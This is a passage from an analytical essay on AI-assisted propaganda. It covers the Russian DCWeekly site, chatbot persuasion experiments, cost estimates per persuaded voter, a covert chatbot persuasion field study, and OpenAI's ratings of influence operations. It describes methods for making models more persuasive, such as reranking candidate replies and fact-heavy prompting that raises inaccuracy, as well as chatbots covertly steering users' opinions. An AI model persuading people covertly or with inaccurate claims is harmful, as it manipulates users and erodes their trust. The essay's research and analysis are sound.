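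The change is greater for people with little money and no staff. In the example, someone working alone goes from 5 posts an hour to 25, and can publish in languages they don't speak.

### A Russian site before and after AI

The best evidence from a real operation concerns DCWeekly.org, a website that published pro-Kremlin and anti-Ukrainian stories. In December 2023, BBC journalists and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub revealed that it belonged to a Russian propaganda network. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared what the site published before and after it began to use AI.

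Until 20 September 2023, DCWeekly copied much of its content from right-leaning outlets. After that date, its operators generally had an AI model rewrite the stories. Wack and colleagues examined 22,889 articles from the two periods, all published before the site was exposed, so the publicity cannot explain the differences between them.

Researchers found that a Russian propaganda site published much more after it began using AI to rewrite stories. ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch* reports that output doubled. The site also drew on more sources and covered a broader range of subjects, and its operators could use the rewriting to adjust each story's tone and emphasis to suit their aims. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles no less credible or persuasive than the earlier ones. *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to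 scale output without sacrificing credibility* (Dolan, 2025) also reports this result.

Wack and colleagues had no access to the site's accounts or payroll, so their results do not prove that AI makes propaganda cheaper, although they are often taken as proof. With AI, DCWeekly produced twice as much text, which did not match its sources and carried the slant its operators wanted. Without AI, they would have had to pay writers to do this. AI therefore saved money compared with hiring writers, but not compared with the site's earlier practice of copying articles, which costs almost nothing and is cheaper than having a model rewrite them.

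It also makes the survey result more impressive. Much of the earlier material came from real partisan outlets, so the rewritten articles were probably being compared with text by professionals writing for an American audience.

A comparison of one site before and after a change cannot rule out other causes. The operators may have hired more people or received more money in the same month, and either could have doubled the output without AI. The war that began when Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, 17 days after the switch, would also give any such site more to write about and a wider range of subjects. Similar sites that did not adopt AI would make a useful comparison, if researchers could find enough of them.

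The survey compared articles on different subjects, so a more gripping set of topics could have hidden a decline in the quality of the writing. It found no drop in persuasiveness, but a small drop would be easy to miss. Whether AI made the articles less persuasive is also a separate question from how much such articles change people's minds at all.

Most importantly, the study measured what the site produced, while premise 3 is about what people see, and a site can double its output without gaining readers. The results show that some propagandists do use AI and that it need not ruin their content, but Narayanan and Kapoor had not claimed otherwise.

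### Whether anyone wants more false content

In 2023 Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded* that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. Others had warned that AI would make false content more plentiful, better made and more personal. Simon and his co-authors replied that people could already find far more falsehoods than they cared to read. If demand limits how much false content people read, most of what AI adds will go unread.

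The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown* questions whether higher-quality writing would help propagandists, since polish could conflict with other aims, such as seeming authentic. An angry post full of spelling mistakes may look more like the work of a real voter. A better writing tool also doesn't provide the data and advertising systems needed to deliver a different message to each person, and most recipients pay little attention to such messages anyway.

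Simon and Altay (2025), in *Consequences of a skewed discourse around generative AI and elections*, argued that mass persuasion is hard with any tool, and that people's votes depend on their circumstances, culture and personal history. They also argued that alarm about AI draws attention away from older threats to elections, such as purges of voter rolls and pressure on journalists. But they accepted that overreacting to AI might, on average, do less harm than underreacting.

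The best support for the demand argument is research on who sees false content. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reviewed behavioural studies and concluded that most people see little of it, contrary to what journalists and public intellectuals think. Exposure is concentrated in a small group with strong motives to look for it.

Suppose 50 people out of 1,000 each see 20 false posts a day and the other 950 see none. The average is one post a day per person, which describes none of them accurately. If propagandists double the supply, the 50 may see 40 posts a day, or they may still see 20 and have more to choose from. The other 950 still see none, because they follow different accounts and search for different things. Most of the extra posts would go to people who already agreed with them.

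This is persuasive, but it has limits. Researchers found low exposure mostly before AI text was common, and exposure could change with the supply of content and the platforms. The small group could also do a lot of damage if it included people willing to threaten election officials, and Budak and colleagues recommend that policy concentrate on such groups. Their review covers false and inflammatory content, but influence operations can also use true stories. For example, the Romanian polls that Sputnik Moldova's former editor turned into Russian articles might not appear in any count of falsehoods.

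Demand may not be fixed, either, because seeing a rumour can lead people to search for information they did not want the day before. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill, two of the researchers who studied DCWeekly, have since followed invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from social media into Google searches. Introducing this work in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) say that Russian operations now try to change what people talk about and rarely try to change what they believe.

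In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), Josh Goldstein and colleagues, including Musser and the disinformation researcher Renée DiResta, had already said they expected cheaper text to bring in more kinds of propagandist and more work for firms that run campaigns for hire. They pointed out that propagandists could adapt a smaller model to tasks such as persuasion, a process called fine-tuning, instead of building a large one, and would be more likely to get hold of a model as other people invested more money in the technology. They also thought that varied, fluent text would be harder to trace than the same message posted from hundreds of accounts.

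That last point weakens premise 3 more than the savings on wages do. The premise treats writing and spreading as separate costs, but bad writing can make spreading more expensive. Musser notes that copied messages, stilted language and mistranslated idioms have often helped investigators identify fake accounts. If an account costs $40 to set up and lasts for 10 posts, it adds $4 to the cost of each post. If better text lets it last for 20 posts, it adds $2 instead, and that saving of $2 per post is more than the $1.58 that AI saved on writing in the example above.

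Better text can't fully hide an influence operation, because platforms also look at how accounts behave. A group of accounts that post at mechanical intervals and mainly interact with one another looks suspicious whatever they write. Careless use of AI also leaves traces. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) reconstructs how one AI-driven campaign produced its texts, using repeated passages and instructions to the model that appeared in the published articles. Someone who read the drafts carefully would have removed those instructions, but paying for that review would have made the campaign more expensive.

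By October 2026 DiResta was writing about agents as well as text generators. She judged that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether they influence public opinion remains uncertain. This is compatible with much of what Simon and Altay say. They disagree with people like DiResta more about how much we should worry while the effects are unknown than about whether AI helps propagandists produce material.

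### Whether agents make distribution cheaper too

Software agents could change the cost of influence operations because they can do more than write. In the campaigns that Frenkel and colleagues described, operators set up hundreds of agents, which opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts about politics, and coordinated what they said. People had little to do once a campaign was running. American officials called this one of the first times that agents using Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign.

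The officials spoke anonymously, gave no costs, and described the campaigns as crude. Still, opening and running accounts is the work that Musser thought might cost more than writing. In the invented campaign, halving the $8 of other costs would save $4 a post, more than twice as much as AI drafting saved. If agents can do that reliably, the total saving would rise from 16% to 56%.

Fake accounts need followers to distribute content, however. In *More sophistication, less slop*, the analytics company Two Six Technologies studied fake accounts linked to Russia and China over three years. The typical account received one reaction, such as a like or a share, for every 3 to 50 posts. But each year about 15 pro-Russian accounts had tens of thousands of followers and averaged 17 to 22 reactions per post, some from other fake accounts.

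At the invented cost of $2.00 a post, these figures put a typical account's writing costs at $6 to $100 per reaction. AI drafts, at an invented $0.42 each, reduce this to between $1.26 and $21. For one of the accounts with a large following, the cost is 9 to 12 cents per reaction even if a person writes every post. Having a large audience therefore cuts the writing cost per reaction at least 50-fold, compared with about fivefold for using AI. This leaves out the cost of acquiring the followers, which matters most and which nobody outside these operations knows.

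An agent might build such an audience by posting for months, but Frenkel and colleagues describe agents that seeded accounts rapidly. Platforms also keep removing fake accounts, and X recently took down a network of 200,000. Cheap agents can replace the accounts within hours, but not their followers.

The alternative is to use someone else's audience, and one way to do that is to pay for it. Bensinger and Thompson (2026), in *An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content*, identified more than 100 people whom an American progressive group had paid up to $30 a post for videos about the cost of living. One of them posed as a struggling young man in Texas, and nearly 3 million people saw one of his videos. That reach was exceptional, but it shows that distribution through real people can be cheap without AI. For $30, the campaign in the example could buy 71 AI-written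 posts, which would bring in between 1 and 24 reactions if typical fake accounts posted them.

Operatives can also reach an audience by deceiving people who already have one. According to Lautman, the operatives behind "Dark Clark" planted invented stories in legitimate Latin American media and impersonated government officials to trick schools into holding events that they could use as propaganda. This takes convincing letters, articles and documents in good Spanish, and the operatives had ChatGPT to help them translate and edit. Because the writing is also how they get distribution, a model that writes well makes both cheaper. It probably helps less with the rest of the deception, such as answering an editor who telephones to check.

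OpenAI found that the Iranian operation posted comments in bulk as well as planting articles. Premise 3 does not apply where comments only have to be counted, as in the 2017 consultation on net neutrality. Officials could once discount a flood of comments by looking for identical wording. Now that a model can phrase each one differently, they would have to check whether each commenter exists, which would make it harder for members of the public to comment anonymously.

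## Whether AI-written messages change people's minds

Premise 4 is that AI-written messages change few minds. The studies described here tested this by showing messages to more than 100,000 people in total and measuring their opinions afterwards. The premise is mostly wrong for people who have agreed to read or chat, but closer to the truth for everyone else, because most people never start the conversation that would persuade them.

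### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers randomly assign participants to groups, so that the groups start with similar opinions on average. One group reads a message or talks to a chatbot. The control group reads nothing or chats about an unrelated topic. If 50% of the first group then agree with a statement, compared with 40% of the control group, the persuasion effect is 10 percentage points. Some researchers contact the same people again weeks later to see how much of the effect remains.

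In many experiments, people instead rate their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, and researchers report the difference between the groups' averages. A ten-point effect on such a scale can occur without anyone switching sides. If 100 people each move from 20 to 30, the average rises by ten points, but all of them still disagree.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary by political scientists on two of the largest studies, lists conditions that such experiments leave out. Outside an experiment, people often choose whether to talk to a persuasive chatbot, they hear competing messages, and they can ignore what they don't want to hear. Paid participants have already agreed to give the chatbot their attention, which is the hardest thing for a propagandist to get.

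### Propaganda written by GPT-3

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) was the first careful test to compare AI-written articles with real propaganda. The researchers took six articles from covert campaigns that probably had Iranian or Russian state backing. They gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating each article's main point, plus three unrelated propaganda articles as style examples, and had it write three new versions of each original.

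In December 2021, researchers surveyed 8,221 American adults using articles on six topics. Each person first rated the main claims of four of the articles without reading them, which provided the control data, and then read articles on the other two topics. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border.

| What people had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
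|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, unselected | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, from better-written instructions | 46.4% |
| The best of three articles from better-written instructions | 52.7% |

GPT-3's persuasion effect was 19.1 points, compared with 23 for the human propagandists. Most of the difference disappeared with a little help from a fluent English speaker, who could discard the two articles that did not make the intended claim or correct the examples given to the model. The last row is less realistic because the researchers used the survey responses to identify the best articles. A propagandist would have to test the articles on readers first, and the highest of three results also partly reflects chance.

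These effects are large partly because the claims were obscure. Few Americans have a settled opinion on who promised to pay for a wall, and someone who has just read an article about it may repeat what it said. Goldstein and colleagues rightly told participants afterwards that the articles came from propaganda sources, but this makes it hard to learn how long the beliefs would have lasted. The study shows that GPT-3 could write propaganda almost as well as the people already writing it, and the survey by Wack and colleagues on a real Russian site is consistent with this.

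AI-written messages can also shift opinions on familiar subjects. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found this in three experiments with 4,829 people, on policies that included a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, Huang and Wang's meta-analysis of 121 experiments found no difference between AI and human persuaders' influence on attitudes or behaviour, though AI had less influence on people's stated intentions.

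### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Narayanan and Kapoor worried more about personalised conversation than about articles. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested the effects of both personalisation and conversation in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). They had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, with the model arguing for a position chosen in advance. Participants had to exchange only two rounds of messages to be paid, but on average they stayed for seven rounds and nine minutes.

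A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved people's opinions by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more than the message did. With GPT-4.5, the conversation added 3.6 points. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

Personalisation added very little. The researchers tried telling the model what a participant thought and why, training it on data about participants' age, politics and other traits, and using such data to select its replies. These methods added 0.43 points on average, and none added more than 1. In Poland, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) also found that withholding personal information from the chatbot did not make it significantly less persuasive (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*). By contrast, *On the conversational persuasiveness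 of GPT-4* describes most scholars as convinced that tailoring messages to individuals works, although others dispute it.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Their results match those of Hackenburg and colleagues on tailoring but not on conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues' British study was far larger, so it could detect a three-point difference that a smaller study might miss.

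Larger models were more persuasive, but each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added only about 1.6 points. OpenAI's later adjustments to GPT-4o had a larger effect. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though both were probably the same size.

The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. In the method that worked, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, predicted how much each would change the listener's mind, and the chatbot sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1-8B, a freely downloadable model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. A propagandist therefore doesn't need the most advanced model or permission from the company that makes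 it. Gathering tens of thousands of training conversations would be harder, unless someone releases a model already trained on them.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight instructions for making a model persuasive, including telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing", in which a persuader first draws out the other person's own experiences. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction just to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than that basic instruction.

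The number of factual claims in a conversation explained much of the difference in persuasion between the settings. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation between claims and persuasion across the eight instructions was 0.76, but with so few instructions, the true figure could be almost anywhere between 0.05 and 0.99. In the researchers' broader analysis of every setting they tried, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion.

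### Voters in three countries

In a study published in *Nature* on the same day, Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on a harder subject, the choice between two candidates in a national election. Participants exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported one of the candidates. All of them knew it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

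| Election | Participants | Gap in candidate preference after the chats (0 to 100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 points |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 points |

The Canadian and Polish figures are for chatbots allowed to use facts. In all three countries, the gap is between people who talked to one candidate's chatbot and people who talked to the other's. There was no neutral group, so the gap combines the effects of two chatbots persuading in opposite directions and is larger than either effect alone. In Canada, for example, people who had talked to the chatbot for Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, were 8.4 points more likely to say they would vote for him than people who had talked to his rival's. Within the first group, support for Carney had risen by only 5.0 points from before the chat.

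News reports differ on which US voters the chatbots moved more. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, while the chatbot for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris voters moved more. In their own analysis, Lin and colleagues found a larger gap among people who leaned towards Trump, which fits Waldron's account better. The effect was about twice as large when the chatbot discussed policies as when it discussed the candidates' characters.

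Americans' views probably shifted less because they already knew what they thought of Trump. The same researchers found much larger effects in Massachusetts, where voters were deciding whether to legalise psychedelic drugs. This experiment did have a control group, whose chatbot argued that cats are better than dogs. Strong opponents of the measure who talked to a chatbot arguing for it ended up 14.8 points more supportive than opponents in the control group. There were only 99 of them, so the figure is imprecise.

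More than a month after the American chats, about a third of each person's change of mind remained. If everyone who didn't return for the follow-up had gone back to their old opinion, it would be a quarter. This estimate relies on a correlation between people's immediate and later changes. A simpler test, comparing the two groups again, found a remaining gap in candidate preference too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers argue that too few people took part in the follow-up to detect it. That is plausible, but it is still less certain that the effect on a presidential vote lasts than that it exists.

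### Why the more persuasive settings were less accurate

Across the British conversations, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, as judged by an AI model that searched the web. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The share of accurate claims was often lower where the models were more persuasive.

| Change to the model | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
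|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Selecting the replies predicted to persuade most | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Training on past persuasive conversations | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |
| Telling a model to make up information | −0.7 points (not significant) | −2.5 points |

The instruction to use facts also reduced the share of accurate claims, from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one of the experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining all the most persuasive settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. Such a chatbot makes about 22 factual claims per conversation, of which six or seven (30%) are inaccurate. An average conversation contains 5.6 claims, of which about one (16%) is inaccurate.

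David Rand, a senior researcher on both studies, told Science News that a chatbot that has to produce a great many facts will run out of good ones and start using worse ones. That would make the falsehoods a by-product of the number of claims. The last row of the table supports this explanation, since instructing the model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also did not find that false claims persuaded people better than true ones once they had allowed for the total number of claims.

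More persuasive models tend to be less accurate, but a developer may be able to avoid this trade-off. Training on past persuasive conversations made the models more accurate without making them less persuasive. In Canada, Lin and colleagues found that chatbots told to avoid facts were both less persuasive, with a gap of about 4 points instead of 10, and less accurate, with scores almost 5 points lower. Perhaps a moderate number of facts improves both persuasion and accuracy, and accuracy suffers only when a model has to produce dozens.

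Accuracy scores for political argument partly measure bias as well as falsehood. The checking model gave one paragraph praising Harris's openness 0 out of 100, mainly because it was subjective and one-sided. In the American experiment, chatbots supporting Trump scored 22.5 points lower than those supporting Harris, and twelve other models showed a similar difference. A group of 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans mostly agreed with the checker's verdicts, so the difference is probably real, but it may not be purely about facts. It was much smaller in Canada, at about 5 points, and Poland, at about 6.

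The trade-off connects the two risks that Narayanan and Kapoor wanted to separate. A campaign worker who believes in a candidate might tell a chatbot to win over voters with good evidence. If the chatbot tells each voter several false things, those are inaccurate outputs, because nobody intended to deceive anyone, and the voters who believe them are over-relying on the model. If a foreign propagandist gave the same model the same instruction and got the same false sentences, that would be deliberate misuse. An audit that looked only for instructions to lie would miss both cases. Removing the false claims would not make the propagandist's chatbot harmless, because, as Rand points out in Waldron's article, an argument made of accurate claims can still mislead by what it leaves out.

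### What it costs to persuade a voter

All these participants had agreed to take part. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) start from the older idea that voters must receive a message before they can accept or reject it, and they estimate the cost of both steps.

Two experiments with about 10,400 people compared chatbots with videos. In the first, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents, while other participants watched a teacher make the case in a three-minute video. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later. In the second experiment, a newer Claude model did no better than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. It also made no difference whether the chatbot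 introduced itself as an AI or as a person.

The cost of persuading one voter is the cost of reaching one person divided by the chance that reaching them changes their mind. For the video, the researchers assumed a cost of $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents a view, for a YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip. They also assumed that only 1% of the lasting 5-point effect would remain, because people watch advertisements less attentively at home than in a paid survey. The resulting effect of 0.05 points means that one person is persuaded for every 2,000 views, at a cost of $100.

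Researchers bought ads through Meta, Facebook's parent company, inviting people to talk to the chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations. Including 5 cents to run the model, each conversation cost $3.68. If 5% of those people change their minds, that comes to $74 per persuaded voter. Offering people $1 to chat lowered the cost per persuaded voter to $53, and recruiting them through the survey company Prolific lowered it to $48.

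The chatbot seems cheaper only because the researchers explicitly assumed that it would keep 100% of its survey effect and the video would keep 1%. The 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted, and the median was 14%. The last column below shows the result if both methods keep 14%.

| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Chen and colleagues' cost per persuaded voter | Cost if both keep 14% of the effect |
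|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | $100 | $7 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | $341 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement with payment | $2.64 | $53 | $377 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement without payment | $3.68 | $74 | $526 |

An unpaid conversation costs about 74 times as much as a view of the video, so to be better value it has to keep at least 74 times as much of its effect as the video does. It may well keep more than the video, because someone who answers a chatbot is paying attention. But Chen and colleagues noticed that people who came through Meta engaged less than those from Prolific, so it is surely too generous to assume that conversations keep their full effect. The $53 figure also includes people who wrote only one message. Counting only the 73 people who wrote at least two raises it to about $73.

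The cost of persuading a voter also depends heavily on how many people respond. Meta showed the paid invitation to 8,253 people, and 73 of them responded, fewer than one in a hundred. If a tenth as many had replied, advertising would have cost about $9.40 per conversation instead of 94 cents, and the cost per persuaded voter would have risen from $53 to about $223. Chen and colleagues suspect that a university's name attracted more replies than a political group's would.

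Low response rates also limit how many people can be persuaded. The researchers calculated that showing the invitation to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000 of them. Showing it to everyone on Prolific in the United States, about 110,000 people, would persuade 5,500. Either group could decide a close election, but a campaign would have to reach half the country's adults to persuade 57,000, and conventional advertising could persuade as many.

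Better chatbots would improve these figures, and the models in these experiments are now old. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI against ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on behaviour as well as opinions in experiments involving petitions. However, doubling a chatbot's persuasiveness would only halve the cost per voter, whereas response rates could differ tenfold between campaigns.

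### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to advertise to get people talking to it, because its users start the conversations. If running the model costs 5 cents per conversation, the figure Chen and colleagues use, and 5% of conversations succeed, the company could persuade a voter for $1. Such a company would seem to be the most dangerous persuader. A field experiment in 2026 tested how much it could influence people without being noticed.

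In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 and had 3,160 registered American voters use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they split the users at random. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's opinion on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The others used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, as in the earlier survey experiments.

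| | Hidden persuasion over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |
| 95% interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The open conversation changed opinions about ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden persuasion on the same subject, among people drawn from the same pool. This result also shows that the large effects found in 2025 were not due to chance.

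The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it do so. After five weeks, only a third had seen a mention, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page to create more opportunities. They had chosen basic income because it fits naturally into conversations about jobs and money. Abortion and immigration would have offered fewer opportunities, since they came up in 0.04% and 0.3% of conversations.

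Rarity was not the only reason, because even among people who did encounter the arguments, the estimated effect was just 0.068 standard deviations. The chatbot's remarks on basic income were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. They were far from the fact-filled discussions that persuaded people in Britain.

Timing explains part of the tenfold difference. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while the hidden arguments might have been weeks old when their effect was measured. If the open conversation's effect fades as opinion changes did in the British study, it would be about 0.14 after a month. That is still twice the effect of the hidden arguments among people who encountered them and four times their effect across the whole group.

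Hidden persuasion also had a drawback for the company. Users in that group were more likely to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A more insistent chatbot would presumably lose more users. Suspicious users may also be harder to convince, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people who see a chatbot as politically biased are less persuaded by it.

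A company determined to change people's minds might have a larger effect than this study found. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues showed that training can make a model more persuasive. The users also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive content. On the other hand, Velez and colleagues paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week and chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views, both of which should have made persuasion easier. They expect smaller effects in a prominent election, but add that even a small effect could matter if the vote is close.

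Premise 4 therefore holds for brief remarks that people come across by chance, but not for people willing to discuss politics with a chatbot for ten minutes. It is weakest on obscure subjects, where even an article written by GPT-3 convinced many readers. The argument against AI disinformation then depends more on premise 3, because persuasive models have little effect if their operators can't get people to listen.

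None of these experiments covers an influence operation in which fake accounts start conversations by replying to strangers on social media. A propagandist could do this without buying advertisements or worrying about losing customers, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a chatbot posing as a person would be just as convincing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* mentions reports that covert operations already hold such conversations. A field trial would have to measure how many strangers reply and how long they keep talking. The closest figure so far comes from Chen and colleagues' invitation on Meta, to which fewer than one in a hundred people responded. That invitation came openly from a university and offered payment.

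## What influence operations using AI have achieved

Premise 5 is that operations using AI have achieved little. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor based it on an absence of reported cases. OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported many cases of propagandists using their models, and most of those operations reached very few people. The main exception is a Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026. It got a story into the Peruvian and Polish press and drew a response from a member of the European Parliament.

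### The Breakout Scale

Both companies rate influence operations on a scale that is older than ChatGPT. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) sorts operations into six categories by how far their content spreads beyond where the operators first post it.

| Category | How far the content has spread | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | A Polish operation produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and died out within hours |
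| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading further on any of them | A pro-Chinese network ran hundreds of accounts on three platforms, but only its own accounts reacted |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before news media covered it |
| 4 | Mainstream media | Reuters briefly reported a false story from an Iranian operation's fake website |
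| 5 | Celebrities or politicians | In 2016 Donald Trump repeated a claim about Google that the Russian outlet Sputnik had promoted |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Russian hackers leaked Democratic Party emails, and the party's chairwoman resigned |

The scale measures how far an operation's messages spread, not whether they change opinions. Nimmo thought investigators could not practically measure changes in opinion while an operation was running. They usually discover it halfway through, don't know what its operators wanted, and can't separate its effect from everything else that shapes opinion on a subject such as a war. But people have to see a message before it can persuade them, and a message that passes from one community to another leaves traces that other investigators can check.

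A rating is therefore a poor guide to audience size. One newspaper article can be enough for Category 4, while the Polish operation, with 15,000 tweets, was rated Category 1. Hostile coverage counts too, so a newspaper that debunks a story can raise the operation's rating even if no reader believes the story. Even Category 6 can involve few people. In May 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston and invited people to bring guns to one of them. Nimmo puts this in Category 6, although fewer than a dozen people came to one rally and about 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt.

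### OpenAI's ratings since 2024

Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* describes five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that OpenAI disclosed in May 2024. None rated above Category 2. Nimmo was by then investigating such operations for OpenAI and had seen how propagandists used AI tools. KQED reported his view, which is also premise 3, that AI helped them write more and translate better but did not solve their main problem, which was distribution.

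OpenAI (2024) gave a higher rating, Category 3, to a Russian operation called Stop News, mainly because other organisations had entered into "information partnerships" with its websites. OpenAI (2025) later reported that the operation's main X account had 172 followers and that none of its posts seemed to have more than four retweets. Its 50 YouTube videos had about 255,000 views, but OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had reshared them or cited them in the media.

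Two Chinese operations were less successful. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes accounts that posed as ordinary Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, and others that criticised American tariffs. OpenAI found no meaningful breakout and rated the activity Category 1. Most of the posts it identified got little or no visible reaction.

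In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described an operation built around a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute. Its website listed famous academics as experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to these experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site, and few people saw a typical post. Their Telegram channels did better, generally with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category 3.

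Until October 2026, OpenAI's record supported premise 5 fairly well. That month it exposed "Dark Clark", the first operation it had rated Category 5. The 30 operations OpenAI had exposed by then are not a random sample. Even if they were, one success among them would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%, so the actual uncertainty is greater than that range suggests.

### "Dark Clark"

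The people behind "Dark Clark" worked from Russia and mostly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny.

Russians appear to have controlled an organisation called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. A fictitious "Mia Clark" hired and paid its researchers. Lautman reports that the centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original research, and that its staff did not know they were working for Russians. OpenAI considered it the most complex front identity it had disrupted, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026).

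Johnson describes the centre as a means of getting propaganda into the news, but the story that earned the high rating reached the news another way. The operators said that in May 2026 they sent Peruvian schools an email that seemed to come from Lima's education authority. It told them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had done so. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Polish outlet then picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who profess support for Bandera from entering the country.

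OpenAI's Category 5 rating is therefore based on one politician's reaction to one news story, a small achievement for the top end of a six-point scale. But Nimmo's Category 6 includes any "concrete action", which covers a school holding an event because of a forged email. OpenAI could have defended a 6 as easily as a 5, which suggests the upper categories are too loosely defined to show how much an operation has achieved.

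Other fakes drew official responses too. During a period of protests in Bolivia, the operators circulated an audio clip in which a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government issued a denial. In another clip, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians. A denial shows that officials thought the claim had spread widely enough to need an answer. It is unknown how many people in La Paz believed the water claim or stored water because of it.

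### "Bogus Bylines"

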